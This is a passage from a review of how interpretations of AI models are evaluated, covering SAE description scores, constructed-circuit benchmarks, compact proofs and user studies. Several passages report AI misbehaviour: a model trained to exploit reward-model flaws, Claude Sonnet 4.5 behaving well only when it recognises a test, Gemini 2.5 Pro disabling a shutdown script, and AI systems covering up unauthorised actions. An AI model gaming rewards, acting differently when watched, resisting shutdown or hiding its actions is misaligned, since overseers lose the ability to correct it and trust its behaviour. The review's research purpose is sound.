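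More specific descriptions are not always more accurate. Ronge and colleagues found five coffee features in a single layer, with descriptions that distinguished, for example, "cafés and coffee culture" from "coffee and its cultural significance". They wrote ten terms to match each description and measured how strongly each feature responded to all the terms. The features did not reliably respond most strongly to the terms written for them. Ordinary detection scores would not reveal this problem, because the passages that don't activate the feature are usually random text, and any of the five descriptions is enough to distinguish a passage about coffee from one about interest rates.

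### High scores for nearly random directions

Korznikov and colleagues got nearly the same description scores from SAEs held close to random directions as from fully trained ones. In their test, a language model described 200 entries from each SAE after reading up to 15 of the passages that activated each entry most strongly. A second model then used each description to classify 100 new passages, half of which activated the entry and half of which were random.

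For BatchTopK, a common type of sparse autoencoder (SAE), the scores were 0.88 with nearly random directions and 0.90 with full training. The score fell sharply when the researchers froze the weights that determine when each entry is active, with only about 30 per cent of entries scoring above 0.7. The score therefore depends on whether an SAE can learn when to activate its entries, but hardly on whether its directions have moved far from random ones.

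This leaves open whether the trained SAE's directions were right. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, some of which occurred far more often than others. Four types of SAE each reconstructed about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the known directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. Real activations may be organised differently, but an SAE can evidently reconstruct activations well while missing most of the directions it is supposed to find.

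### How much the procedure moves the score

A score also depends on decisions unrelated to the feature. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied four of them: the collection of texts, the random draw of passages from it, the model that writes the description, and the description's wording, with its meaning unchanged. They scored about 250 features under each condition and calculated an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from consistent differences between features. A value of 1 means every feature keeps its score when the procedure changes, while a value near 0 means a feature's score under one procedure does not help predict its score under another.

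| What changed (Pythia 160M) | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Random draw of passages | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Model writing the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Values below 0.5 are conventionally considered poor. Scores can legitimately change with the texts, because a feature for program code might deserve a different score on Wikipedia. But this doesn't account for score changes on a new random draw from the same collection, and it doesn't easily explain why the ten features with the best simulation scores on one general web collection overlapped with the best ten on another no more than expected by chance. Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording changed, which suggests that the scorer was responding to phrasing as well as meaning.

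These choices together accounted for more of the variation than the type of SAE did. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59 per cent of the variation and the type of SAE for less than 7 per cent. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that comparisons between papers may reflect differences in procedure rather than in the SAEs.

Noise from random draws largely cancels out when scores are averaged over hundreds of features, so it matters more when choosing one feature to study than when comparing the averages of two SAEs. Using a different collection of texts, however, can shift the whole average. Across four collections, the mean simulation score on Pythia ranged from 0.567 to 0.705, while the mean detection score ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688.

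### Getting the answers right without the description

The number of marked tokens in a test passage can reveal whether the feature is active there. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring SAE features. In an active passage, the software marks every token on which the feature reaches at least 30 per cent of its peak in that passage. An inactive passage has no such tokens, so the software marks a fixed number at random. It bases that number on how many tokens are active at all in the active passages, even weakly, so inactive passages usually have more marks, with an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 in active passages.

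For one feature, every active passage had one mark and every inactive passage had two, so anyone who noticed this could have classified all 25 passages correctly without reading them or the description. Chen applied a similar rule to 1,001 stored tests of 500 features from GPT-2 small. The rule was to answer "no" when a passage had the number of marks that the software gives inactive passages, and "yes" otherwise. Its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions.

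The comparison slightly favours the rule, because Chen gave it the number of marks to find. A version that used only the marks scored 0.902 on 500 further features, while the language models scored 0.844. It was unclear which did better on a small set of tests from Gemma, a different model.

To check whether scorers relied on the shortcut, Chen rebuilt the tests so that active and inactive passages had the same pattern of marks. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, no better than guessing, but the score of a Llama model that had done some of the original scoring changed by only 0.001. So there is no sign that the shortcut inflated this model's results, although a score of 0.84 is less impressive when a rule that ignores the description can beat it.

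In simulation tests on the same website, the software cuts each passage around the feature's peak, so the strongest activation falls on the middle token in 91.3 per cent of active passages. Predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for the rest, again without using the description, gives an average correlation of 0.732 with the real activations.

Chen did not find that either shortcut had put features in the wrong order. But the test covered only 49 features, and it never detected a shortcut that Chen planted in half of a similar set. The shortcuts could therefore still affect published rankings.

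### Auditing the benchmarks

SAE researchers compare new designs on SAEBench, a standard collection of tests that includes a description score based on detection. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked six of its tests. Three could be compared with known answers, using artificial activations from *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which combines 16,384 known feature directions in realistic ways. Chanin measured an SAE's true quality by pairing its entries with the known directions and averaging the cosine similarity of the pairs. The audit covered 35 trained SAEs with 4,096 entries each, and a "perfect" SAE that had 4,096 of the true directions and their exact activations.

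Sparse probing, which measures how well a few SAE entries predict a property, correlated fairly closely with true quality. The correlation was above 0.8 when the probe used 16 entries and the properties combined several features. But most of the trained SAEs scored above 0.99 on single features, so the test could barely distinguish good SAEs from better ones.

The other two tests did much worse. Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe that has learned a false association, such as treating all doctors as men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers remove the relevant SAE entries. At its usual setting, it ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 entries removed, its correlation with true quality was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether removing entries for one category, such as a profession,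 leaves other categories unaffected. At its usual setting, its correlation with true quality was −0.03. On a real language model, with 500 entries removed, both scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

Chanin could not check the description score in this way, because artificial features have no meaning to put into words, so the audit measured only how repeatable the score was. Over five runs on the same SAE, the average was 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. This fits the finding that averages are steadier than the scores of individual features. Two SAEs scored once each would need to differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. If the same noise applies to the trained and nearly random SAEs, the gap of 0.02 between them is close to the detection limit.

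The gap in description scores between two competitive SAE designs may be even smaller. Chanin trained four closely related designs with three random seeds each. The designs differed by clearly more than chance on only 7 of 34 measures, and the description score was not one of them.

### Checking that the description matters

Some researchers compare the scorer's judgements with people's. *C²R* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini matched human judgements of whether a feature would be active 97.3 per cent of the time. This suggests that the scorer is reliable, but a person reading the same easy passages will be just as unlikely to discover that the coffee feature responds to coffins.

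A more direct check is to give the scorer a different feature's description. If the score stays high, the description was not responsible for it. Chen combined this control with natural windows, which are 64-token passages cut at random positions so that the peak could fall anywhere. In these windows, predicting a peak in the middle gave a correlation of only 0.003. Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers, reached 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.194 and 0.019. The descriptions therefore contain information about the features.

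Jev had scored higher, at 0.478, on the website's own passages. Chen varied the centring of the peaks and the length of the passages separately, and found that the difference came from length rather than centring.

Shuffling is a lenient control, however. For the "coff" feature, the mistaken description "references to coffee" would easily outscore one about tax law. To expose that kind of mistake, a test needs passages that nearly fit the description.

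### Weak activations and near misses

Paulo and colleagues compared ways of choosing the passages that the describing model reads. Descriptions based only on the strongest activations were often concise and accurate for those passages but missed much of the other text that activated the feature. Passages drawn from the whole range of activations gave broader descriptions, which sometimes fitted the strongest cases less well or became too vague to be useful. A feature that has one meaning when it activates strongly and several when it activates weakly may have no good short description.

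Recent papers also use the whole range of activations for scoring. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the scorer sorts documents into several levels of activation, including none, and the score measures how well this order matches the actual order. A description that fits only the strongest activations should score lower on this test.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also tests descriptions on near misses, which are passages where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. For a feature about café culture, these might be passages about growing coffee. The test for each feature includes up to 50 near misses, 50 random inactive passages, and up to 50 active passages from across the range of activation strengths. Two different language models write descriptions and test each other's. *Sparse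 Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, likewise treats each description as a hypothesis to test on new examples and difficult negatives.

Including weakly activating passages in a test is not enough to make its scores trustworthy. The test that gave nearly random directions a score of 0.88 already included passages with varying activation strengths, but its inactive passages were random.

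### What the feature does to the output

All these scores concern the inputs that activate a feature, but some features are easier to describe by their effects. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation. Its detection score was only 0.6, because the texts that activate it have no simple pattern.

To score such features, the researchers let the model write text with and without an intervention on the feature. A scorer then estimates how probable the description is after reading each text:

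score = the mean of [log p(description, given the altered text) − log p(description, given the normal text)].

A positive score means the altered text makes the description more likely. Researchers should compare only interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough intervention can make any model produce repetitive text that is trivial to describe.

Interventions can also expose a wrong label. Given a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, Llama wrote about a coffin. When Ronge and colleagues suppressed the "coff" feature, it wrote about a casket instead. Llama used a different word for the same object, as one would expect if the feature tracks letters. Results can depend on the strength of the intervention, so a single failed attempt is weak evidence against a description. A weak intervention on a tennis feature changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball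 to soccer, and only a stronger one produced tennis.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), points to a test of effects that does separate trained SAEs from partly random ones. The test uses a task in which a model chooses between "Mary" and "John", and measures whether changing a few SAE entries can reproduce the effect of patching in activations from another prompt. SAEs with directions frozen at random did markedly worse than trained ones. But in another test of effects, in which Korznikov and colleagues edited facts, SAEs with nearly random directions had matched trained ones. Shi and colleagues add that in two other layers, one of them in a different model, trained and partly random SAEs all scored close to 0.5 on fact editing, so the test revealed little about either.

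## Testing interpretations against known answers, practical tasks and proofs

When one language model grades another's descriptions, both can miss the same thing. Researchers can avoid this by checking interpretations against something outside the method that produced them. They can compare an interpretation with the known mechanism of a network they built, see whether it helps with a practical task, or use it to prove something about the network.

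### Compiling a program into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues built *Tracr* (2023), a compiler that turns a short program written in RASP into the weights of a transformer. RASP is a language whose operations match what attention heads and MLP blocks can do.

One simple program calculates the share of tokens so far that are "x" at each position in a text. It marks each "x" as 1 and every other token as 0, then averages the marks up to the current position.

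| Position | Token | Is it "x"? | Share of "x" so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | a | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | x | 1 | 0.67 |

The compiler works out which values each variable can take and gives each variable its own coordinates in the residual stream. The token's identity gets one coordinate for each possible token, and the other two variables get one each. The compiler turns the marking step into an MLP block that reads the token's coordinates and writes 1 or 0, since this step uses only the current position. It turns averaging, which requires information from other positions, into an attention head that attends equally to the current token and all earlier ones. It then arranges these parts in layers so that each value is computed before another part uses it.

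A correct circuit search on this network returns exactly that MLP block, that head and the connections between them.

However, a compiled network is much simpler than a trained one. Most of its weights are zero, and no two variables share a direction, so a method that fails under superposition might still do well on it. Lindner and colleagues partly addressed this by training a compression of the residual stream into fewer dimensions, which can force variables to share them.

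### Training a network to contain a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) took another approach in *InterpBench*. They started from a known program but trained an ordinary transformer to carry it out, so its weights look more like those of other trained networks. They assigned each variable in the program to a component, such as an attention head, and trained the network on three requirements:

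- On normal inputs, the network must give the right answer.
- When a component assigned to a variable receives its activation from another input, the output must change as the program's would after the same swap.
- When a component with no assigned variable receives an activation from another input, the output must stay the same.

Earlier work had used the first two requirements. Without the third, the network could satisfy both and still do part of its computation in components outside the intended circuit. The scoring would then wrongly penalize a search that reported those components.

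The circuit is known only to the extent that the training succeeded, and only at the level of whole components, because the training doesn't determine how a head encodes its variable. These networks are therefore good for testing whether a search finds the right heads, but they don't provide a list of true directions for checking an SAE.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used one of these networks in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, alongside four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. The benchmark has two parts, one for finding circuits and one for finding where a network represents a variable.

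In the first part, each method ranks a model's connections, and the benchmark measures the faithfulness of circuits of many sizes. One score is the average faithfulness across sizes, where higher is better, and the other is the average distance between faithfulness and 1, where lower is better. Suppose method A's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.9 at every size and method B's have 1.3. Method B has the higher average faithfulness because its circuits produce more of the behaviour than the full model does, but method A has the better distance score, 0.1 to 0.3, because its circuits are closer to the model. The distance score is usually more useful to a researcher who wants to know how the model works.

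Attribution methods, such as the EAP-IG searches described earlier, performed best, along with methods that use gradient descent to learn which connections to keep. But only the constructed network has a list of correct connections. On the ordinary models, the benchmark measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, and several different circuits may do this equally well.

For the second part, Mueller and colleagues proposed a causal model for each task. In multiple-choice questions, for example, one variable is the position of the correct option, and a later one is the letter printed beside it. To test whether a set of features carries the position, they copied those features from a prompt whose third option is correct into one whose first option is correct. If the features do carry it, the network should then give the third option's letter.

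Distributed alignment search did best on this part of the benchmark. The comparison favours it because it trains on examples of the kind of swap the benchmark scores, whereas an SAE learns its directions before anyone has chosen a task. But SAE features also did no better on these tasks than plain neurons, which require no extra training, even though many people had hoped that SAEs would provide ready-made variables.

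### An audit for a planted objective

Researchers can also plant a goal, rather than a circuit, in a model and ask others to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model on documents describing made-up flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then rewarded the language model for exploiting some of these flaws. It also exploited others that it had only encountered in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general tendency to seek high scores from reward models.

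Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective. Those three teams used techniques including SAEs, prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, without access to its weights or training data.

This is a demanding test, because the auditors had to decide both what to look for and where. But the successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) praise the study but point out that some of the training documents were obviously suspicious, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated search for strange text. Such documents wouldn't exist for a model that developed a bad objective by accident.

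### Whether constructed networks resemble ordinary ones

Success on a constructed network is weaker evidence about a method than failure. A method that can't find a two-component circuit in a compiled network is unlikely to find one in a large language model. But success may depend on properties that only constructed networks have, such as separate coordinates for each variable or a clean division between the circuit and the rest of the network.

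Nanda and colleagues worry about this enough to leave toy models, very small language models and specially constructed models off their list of good places to explore. They think these models are so different from the most advanced ones that researchers can easily end up studying quirks that won't generalise. They still accept such projects if they have a convincing link to a larger goal.

The alternative is to study an ordinary model, where nobody knows the answer. Researchers can make constructed networks less tidy, and so more like ordinary ones, but each step makes it harder to be sure what the network does. *InterpBench*'s circuits are already less certain than *Tracr*'s, because they come from training and researchers have to check them by intervention, whereas *Tracr* guarantees its circuits by construction.

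### Comparing SAEs with simpler tools

Practical tasks let researchers test an interpretation without already knowing the model's mechanism. If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds the concepts a model uses, it should help with something people want to do.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) improve probes, using 113 classification datasets. They chose conditions in which an SAE ought to help: few examples, very unequal numbers of positive and negative examples, incorrect labels, and test texts that differ from the training texts. Their main model, Gemma 2 9B, has 3,584 activations per token in a layer, so a probe trained directly on those activations with 20 examples has far more weights than examples and can easily fit noise. If one SAE entry corresponded to the property being classified, a probe trained on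 the SAE's entries would only need to find that one.

Probes that used SAE features beat the others on some datasets. To check whether this was more than luck, the researchers imagined an analyst who picks whichever of several methods does best on validation data. Adding SAE probes to the options did not consistently improve the results on test data.

The researchers also looked for uses that depend on being able to read the features. For example, SAE entries helped expose wrong labels and misleading patterns in datasets, but simpler methods could expose them too, once the researchers knew to try. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reports similarly disappointing results for steering, which means changing a model's activations to push its answers towards a concept. Prompting the model worked better than any tested method of altering its internals, and SAEs were not competitive.

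These comparisons show that an SAE is often unnecessary when someone already knows which concept they want and can collect examples of it. They are weaker evidence about whether SAEs help find concepts nobody has thought of, because every dataset starts with a named property. They also can't show that an SAE's features are false, because a feature could describe the model correctly and still add nothing to a probe that can extract the same information directly.

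### Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme

Partly because of results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team no longer focuses on completely reverse-engineering networks, as Nanda and colleagues explain in their December 2025 post. The team now works on problems it considers important for making artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, go well.

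Under this approach, a project starts with a larger goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they are being tested. The team then chooses a proxy task that can be measured on today's models and should indicate progress towards the goal. Researchers try simple methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and turn to complicated ones only if those fail.

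The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and now thinks it measured the wrong things. It could tell that a new design rebuilt activations more accurately, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful for a given purpose. The team learned more by testing predictions. It had expected probes built from a few SAE features to generalize better to unfamiliar inputs, but this was mostly false. It still regards SAEs as useful for discovering unexpected things inside a model.

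Its main example of success comes from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to zero, but the model had become better at recognising them and was behaving well in response. Researchers computed a direction in the model's activations from a pair of contrasting prompts, one of which suggested a test. When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

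This changed the conclusion of a real safety assessment without anyone having to explain the whole model. But the result depends on an interpretation of the direction and doesn't show that the interpretation is correct. If the direction also carried something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it might have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Nanda and colleagues raise this possibility, though they don't think it happened here.

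Researchers can sometimes test an explanation of a model's behaviour without examining its internals. One team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally disabled a script meant to shut it down, even after being told to allow the shutdown. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish its maths problems first. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. This is good evidence for confusion in that setting, but some coding models from another company occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

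### The case against mechanistic explanations

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) is more sceptical. It argues that neural networks are complex systems, like the weather or a brain, whose behaviour comes from huge numbers of weak interactions. Meteorologists do not forecast rain by tracking molecules, and the essay argues that there is similarly little reason to expect researchers to understand an AI system by tracking neurons.

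The essay also argues that an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind must leave out many unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while such an explanation takes up perhaps a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the weights do, a much smaller model should have been able to do the same job.

This argument is strong against a short explanation of everything a model does, but weaker against explanations of a single behaviour, because much of the model may be irrelevant to that behaviour. Whether a particular behaviour has a short explanation has to be tested. As described earlier, the number of neurons needed per token grows in larger models, which suggests that some behaviours have no short explanation. The point about unusual cases applies even to single behaviours.

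The AI Frontiers essay also cites the field's record, concluding that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". For example, some methods for highlighting the parts of an image that a model relied on gave nearly the same pictures after researchers randomised some of the model's layers. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers spent months identifying the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used in one task, but those components became less effective when the task's format changed slightly. SAEs also did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

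That conclusion is too strong given the later Sonnet 4.5 audit. But the audit's method was closer to what the essay recommends than to what it criticises. The essay favours top-down representation engineering, which finds and alters patterns across many neurons without first explaining each neuron. A direction computed from two prompts is one such pattern. The audit is therefore better evidence for studying a model's internals than for breaking the model down into parts.

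### Whether usefulness is enough

Critics of the pragmatic programme fear that it will crowd out efforts to understand models. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals but are judged against methods that don't require it. Their research then survives only if it beats those methods on a task, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. The post adds that tools meant to monitor a model's thoughts by turning activations into written explanations can describe thoughts the model never had.

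In a comment on the DeepMind post, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected that people usually can't say in advance what a major scientific discovery will be good for. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have planned their work around its applications. Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but think the field already has more curiosity-driven research than it needs.

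A more direct objection is that success without understanding may not extend to new situations. Suppose a future model recognises tests in two ways, by their artificial wording and by checking whether the events described really happened. Researchers subtract a direction that tracks artificial wording, and the model misbehaves on tests it can recognise only by wording, as they hoped. On a test where it can check the events, the model still recognises the test and behaves well, so the researchers may think it is safe. Researchers who knew about both methods would not make that mistake. Joshi and colleagues' warning about practical tasks, described earlier, applies here.

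Nanda and colleagues accept that a proxy task can mislead. For example, a lie detector that only detects when a model openly states in its reasoning that it should lie would score perfectly on a test full of such statements but miss strategic deception. They respond by continually asking how a method could succeed at the task without achieving the goal, and by counting tests of understanding as practical tasks. If researchers think one direction controls refusals, for instance, they can predict that removing it will make the model comply with harmful requests, and then check.

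This reply answers the claim that pragmatic research must ignore understanding, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about new situations, because researchers can only test the predictions they think to make, on models that already exist. More ambitious research has the same limit, and a complete explanation would help with new situations only if someone could produce it.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

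A year after DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift. The team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), it now concentrates on work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on research that describes models' thinking at other levels of abstraction.

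One of the reasons is relevant to DeepMind's advice to start with a model's written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, a model's written reasoning will reveal less about what it is doing, and researchers will need to look at its activations more often.

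The other main reason is demand for investigations when something goes wrong. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and people want to know why. According to Lindsey, the answers often depend on what a model was thinking when it acted. Such an investigation is a practical task, but it produces an explanation, so the doubts in earlier sections still apply.

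Lindsey's team also uses tasks somewhat differently. Nanda and colleagues, who asked Lindsey about this, report that the team tends to explore an interesting behaviour freely and uses an objective task mainly to confirm its findings at the end. This leaves more room for unexpected explanations, but gives researchers fewer checks against believing a wrong one before the final test.

The shift at two leading companies shows where experienced researchers expect results soon. It is weaker evidence that full understanding is impossible, because both teams also have short deadlines and particular problems to solve. Barez and colleagues leave open whether current mechanistic methods can deal with failures that behavioural tests miss.

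### How an interpretation can shorten a proof

A proof can check an interpretation without a known mechanism to compare it with or a practical use for it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied small transformers trained to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer had one layer, with one attention head and no MLP block.

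Running such a network on all 64⁴ possible sequences, about 16.8 million, proves exactly how accurate it is. This requires no understanding of how the network works, but it soon becomes impossible for longer sequences or larger vocabularies. An interpretation can shorten the proof by showing that many of these cases need no separate check.

The researchers interpreted the head as attending much more to larger numbers and copying what it attends to. On average, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it, so 40 gets about 480 times as much as 35. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

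Their first shortcut means the proof only needs to cover sequences with at most three different numbers. In the sequence (5, 12, 40, 20), for example, the largest number is 40 and the last, where the network gives its answer, is 20. A simplified version keeps the same largest and last numbers and fills the remaining places using at most one other number from the sequence, as in (5, 5, 40, 20) or (12, 12, 40, 20). They proved that if a network of this type is right on every simplified version, it must also be right on the original. This is because the head's output is a weighted blend, so if the network is right when the remaining numbers are all 5s and when they are all 12s, it is also right when they are a mix of the two.

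To shorten the proof further, the researchers stopped checking every combination of three numbers. When the other numbers are far enough below the largest, the network gives them very little attention, so the researchers could assume the worst about what it copies from them. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. They assign the unexplained parts of the network whatever values would do the most harm, rather than a neutral value.

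### The cost of a shorter proof

The table gives averages over 151 networks trained with different random seeds. The researchers estimated the number of calculations to the nearest power of 2.

| Proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Also assume the worst about small numbers and other parts | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
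| The same, without a trick for combining worst cases | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The second proof is about 4 million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third is another 16 times shorter, and its guarantee is much lower. The networks are just as accurate in the lower rows, but the guarantees are weaker because the proofs assume losses of accuracy that don't occur.

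The trick in the last row shows how understanding a network can tighten a guarantee about it. Suppose the network's margin of safety is the sum of two parts, y and −y + z, where y is either 0 or 10 and z is either −1 or 1. The ys cancel, so the true minimum of the sum is −1. A proof that finds the worst case of each part separately gives 0 for the first and −11 for the second, for a total of −11, because it uses y = 0 in the first part and y = 10 in the second. If researchers know that the second part depends mostly on y, they can move its average, −y, into the first part. The first part is then always 0 and the second is z, so the proof gives −1.

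A more faithful interpretation should give a better guarantee for a proof of the same length, and the study found some evidence of this. Several short proofs relied on the network's attention scores following a single pattern based on the size of each number. Networks that followed the pattern more closely tended to have higher guaranteed accuracy. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, how closely networks followed the pattern accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in guaranteed accuracy.

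*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs because they can test any mechanistic explanation for both accuracy and simplicity, regardless of how researchers found it. A strong guarantee isn't enough on its own, since checking every case gives a perfect guarantee without explaining anything. A weak guarantee is hard to interpret because the explanation may be wrong, or it may be right but nobody has found a clever way to use it in a proof. A short proof doesn't show that its explanation is the only one, and it covers only the stated property and range of inputs. The method can handle any formally defined property, such as accuracy, but deception may not have a formal definition, as discussed at the start.

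### How far the proofs reach

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) also applied this kind of test to the explanation of these networks, mentioned in the first section, that combined two earlier ones. It turned all of the competing explanations into proofs, and the new explanation gave better guarantees with shorter proofs. For a substantial fraction of the networks, the guaranteed accuracy was close to the real accuracy, which strongly supports the explanation for those networks but not for the others.

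Larger networks are harder to prove things about because small errors accumulate. Suppose an interpretation leaves out 100 small effects, each of which changes the output by 1 in one direction or the other. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel and typically add up to about 10. But if the directions are unknown, a proof has to allow for a total of 100. Gross and colleagues had this problem even with one-layer networks. When they simplified each of the matrices that produce the attention scores, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

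Writing a separate proof for every network and task also takes a lot of work. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) proposes automating this with a crosscoder, which resembles an SAE but uses one list of entries to rebuild the activations of many layers at once. The proof bounds the reconstruction error as it passes through the network. Each layer can multiply the earlier error by some factor and adds new error. If every layer could double the earlier error and add 1, the bound would be 1 after the first layer, 3 after the second and 1,023 after the tenth.

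With current crosscoders, the resulting bound for a whole model is too loose to guarantee anything. The researchers did, however, get meaningful bounds within single MLP blocks of a small model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. Much of the error came from several features acting on the same neuron, so they added a training penalty that encourages one feature to dominate each neuron. With the penalty, keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron in the model's middle layer preserved 63 per cent of the full reconstruction's performance, compared with 10 per cent without it. A stronger penalty made the features even simpler but made the reconstruction worse.

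Other researchers prove narrower statements with tools built for verifying neural networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits with guarantees that cover a continuous range of inputs or patched values, whereas normal tests cover only a sample. It depends on verification software that can't yet handle the most advanced models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) starts from a mechanism found on one input and tries to prove that it persists when the input changes slightly. At one layer of GPT-2, the proved result and an estimate from random sampling still differed by 30.2 percentage points.

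Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case assumptions with estimates of what typically happens. Errors that usually cancel would then affect the result much less, and longer chains of layers might become manageable. But an estimate of typical behaviour can be wrong about rare inputs, which a proof would have covered.

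## How interpretations affect readers, researchers and institutions

Interpretations influence whether users rely on a chatbot, what researchers study next, and whether regulators decide that a company has described its system properly. An interpretation can mislead any of these people even if its numbers are right. Most of the evidence about how this happens concerns explanations of AI answers and decisions, and only a little concerns claims about internal representations.

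### Showing users a model's activations

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) ran one of the first experiments in which ordinary people saw information taken from a model's activations. Eighty participants wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot, then talked to it for ten minutes. Before the conversation, 42 saw a chart predicting the chatbot's personality traits, while the other 38 saw only definitions of those traits.

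To measure empathy, the researchers had a small Llama model answer the same questions twice, once instructed to be empathetic and once instructed to be cold. They subtracted the average activations for the cold answers from those for the empathetic ones to get a direction. The chart showed how far the activations at the end of a participant's instructions lay along that direction. The researchers measured seven other pairs of traits the same way.

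After the conversation, people who had seen the chart rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 for the others (p = 0.042). They were no more confident than the others that they could predict its unintended behaviour, revised their instructions about as often, and ended up with similar chatbots. They still rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7.

The evidence that the chart raised trust is weak. Both groups had also rated their trust beforehand, and the change in trust did not differ significantly between them. Of the ten questionnaire comparisons, only the one for final trust had a p-value below 0.05. If the comparisons were independent and there were no real effects, at least one would have a p-value that low about 40 per cent of the time. The study also asked people how well they thought they could predict the chatbot, rather than testing them, so it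 can't show whether the chart made their predictions more accurate.

Before seeing the chart, participants estimated how strongly their chatbot would show each trait, and for 11 of 15 traits their estimates differed significantly from the chart's scores. Karny and colleagues conclude that users misjudge their chatbots, but some of the errors may be in the scores, which are themselves an interpretation. The researchers did not compare the estimates with how the chatbots behaved in conversation. They did check the scores on instructions written to express each trait at one of five levels. The intended level accounted for 73 to 90 per cent of the variation in scores for five traits, including empathy, but only 34 per cent for hallucination, the tendency to make things up.

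### Explanations that persuade

Three other experiments tested explanations of AI answers or decisions, not of internal representations, so they are relevant to interpretability only by analogy. Two of them, though, measured people's judgements as well as their feelings.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (May 2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati gave people difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, along with an AI's answers. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each one they judged correctly. The participants were split into five groups of 25.

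| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| A case for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
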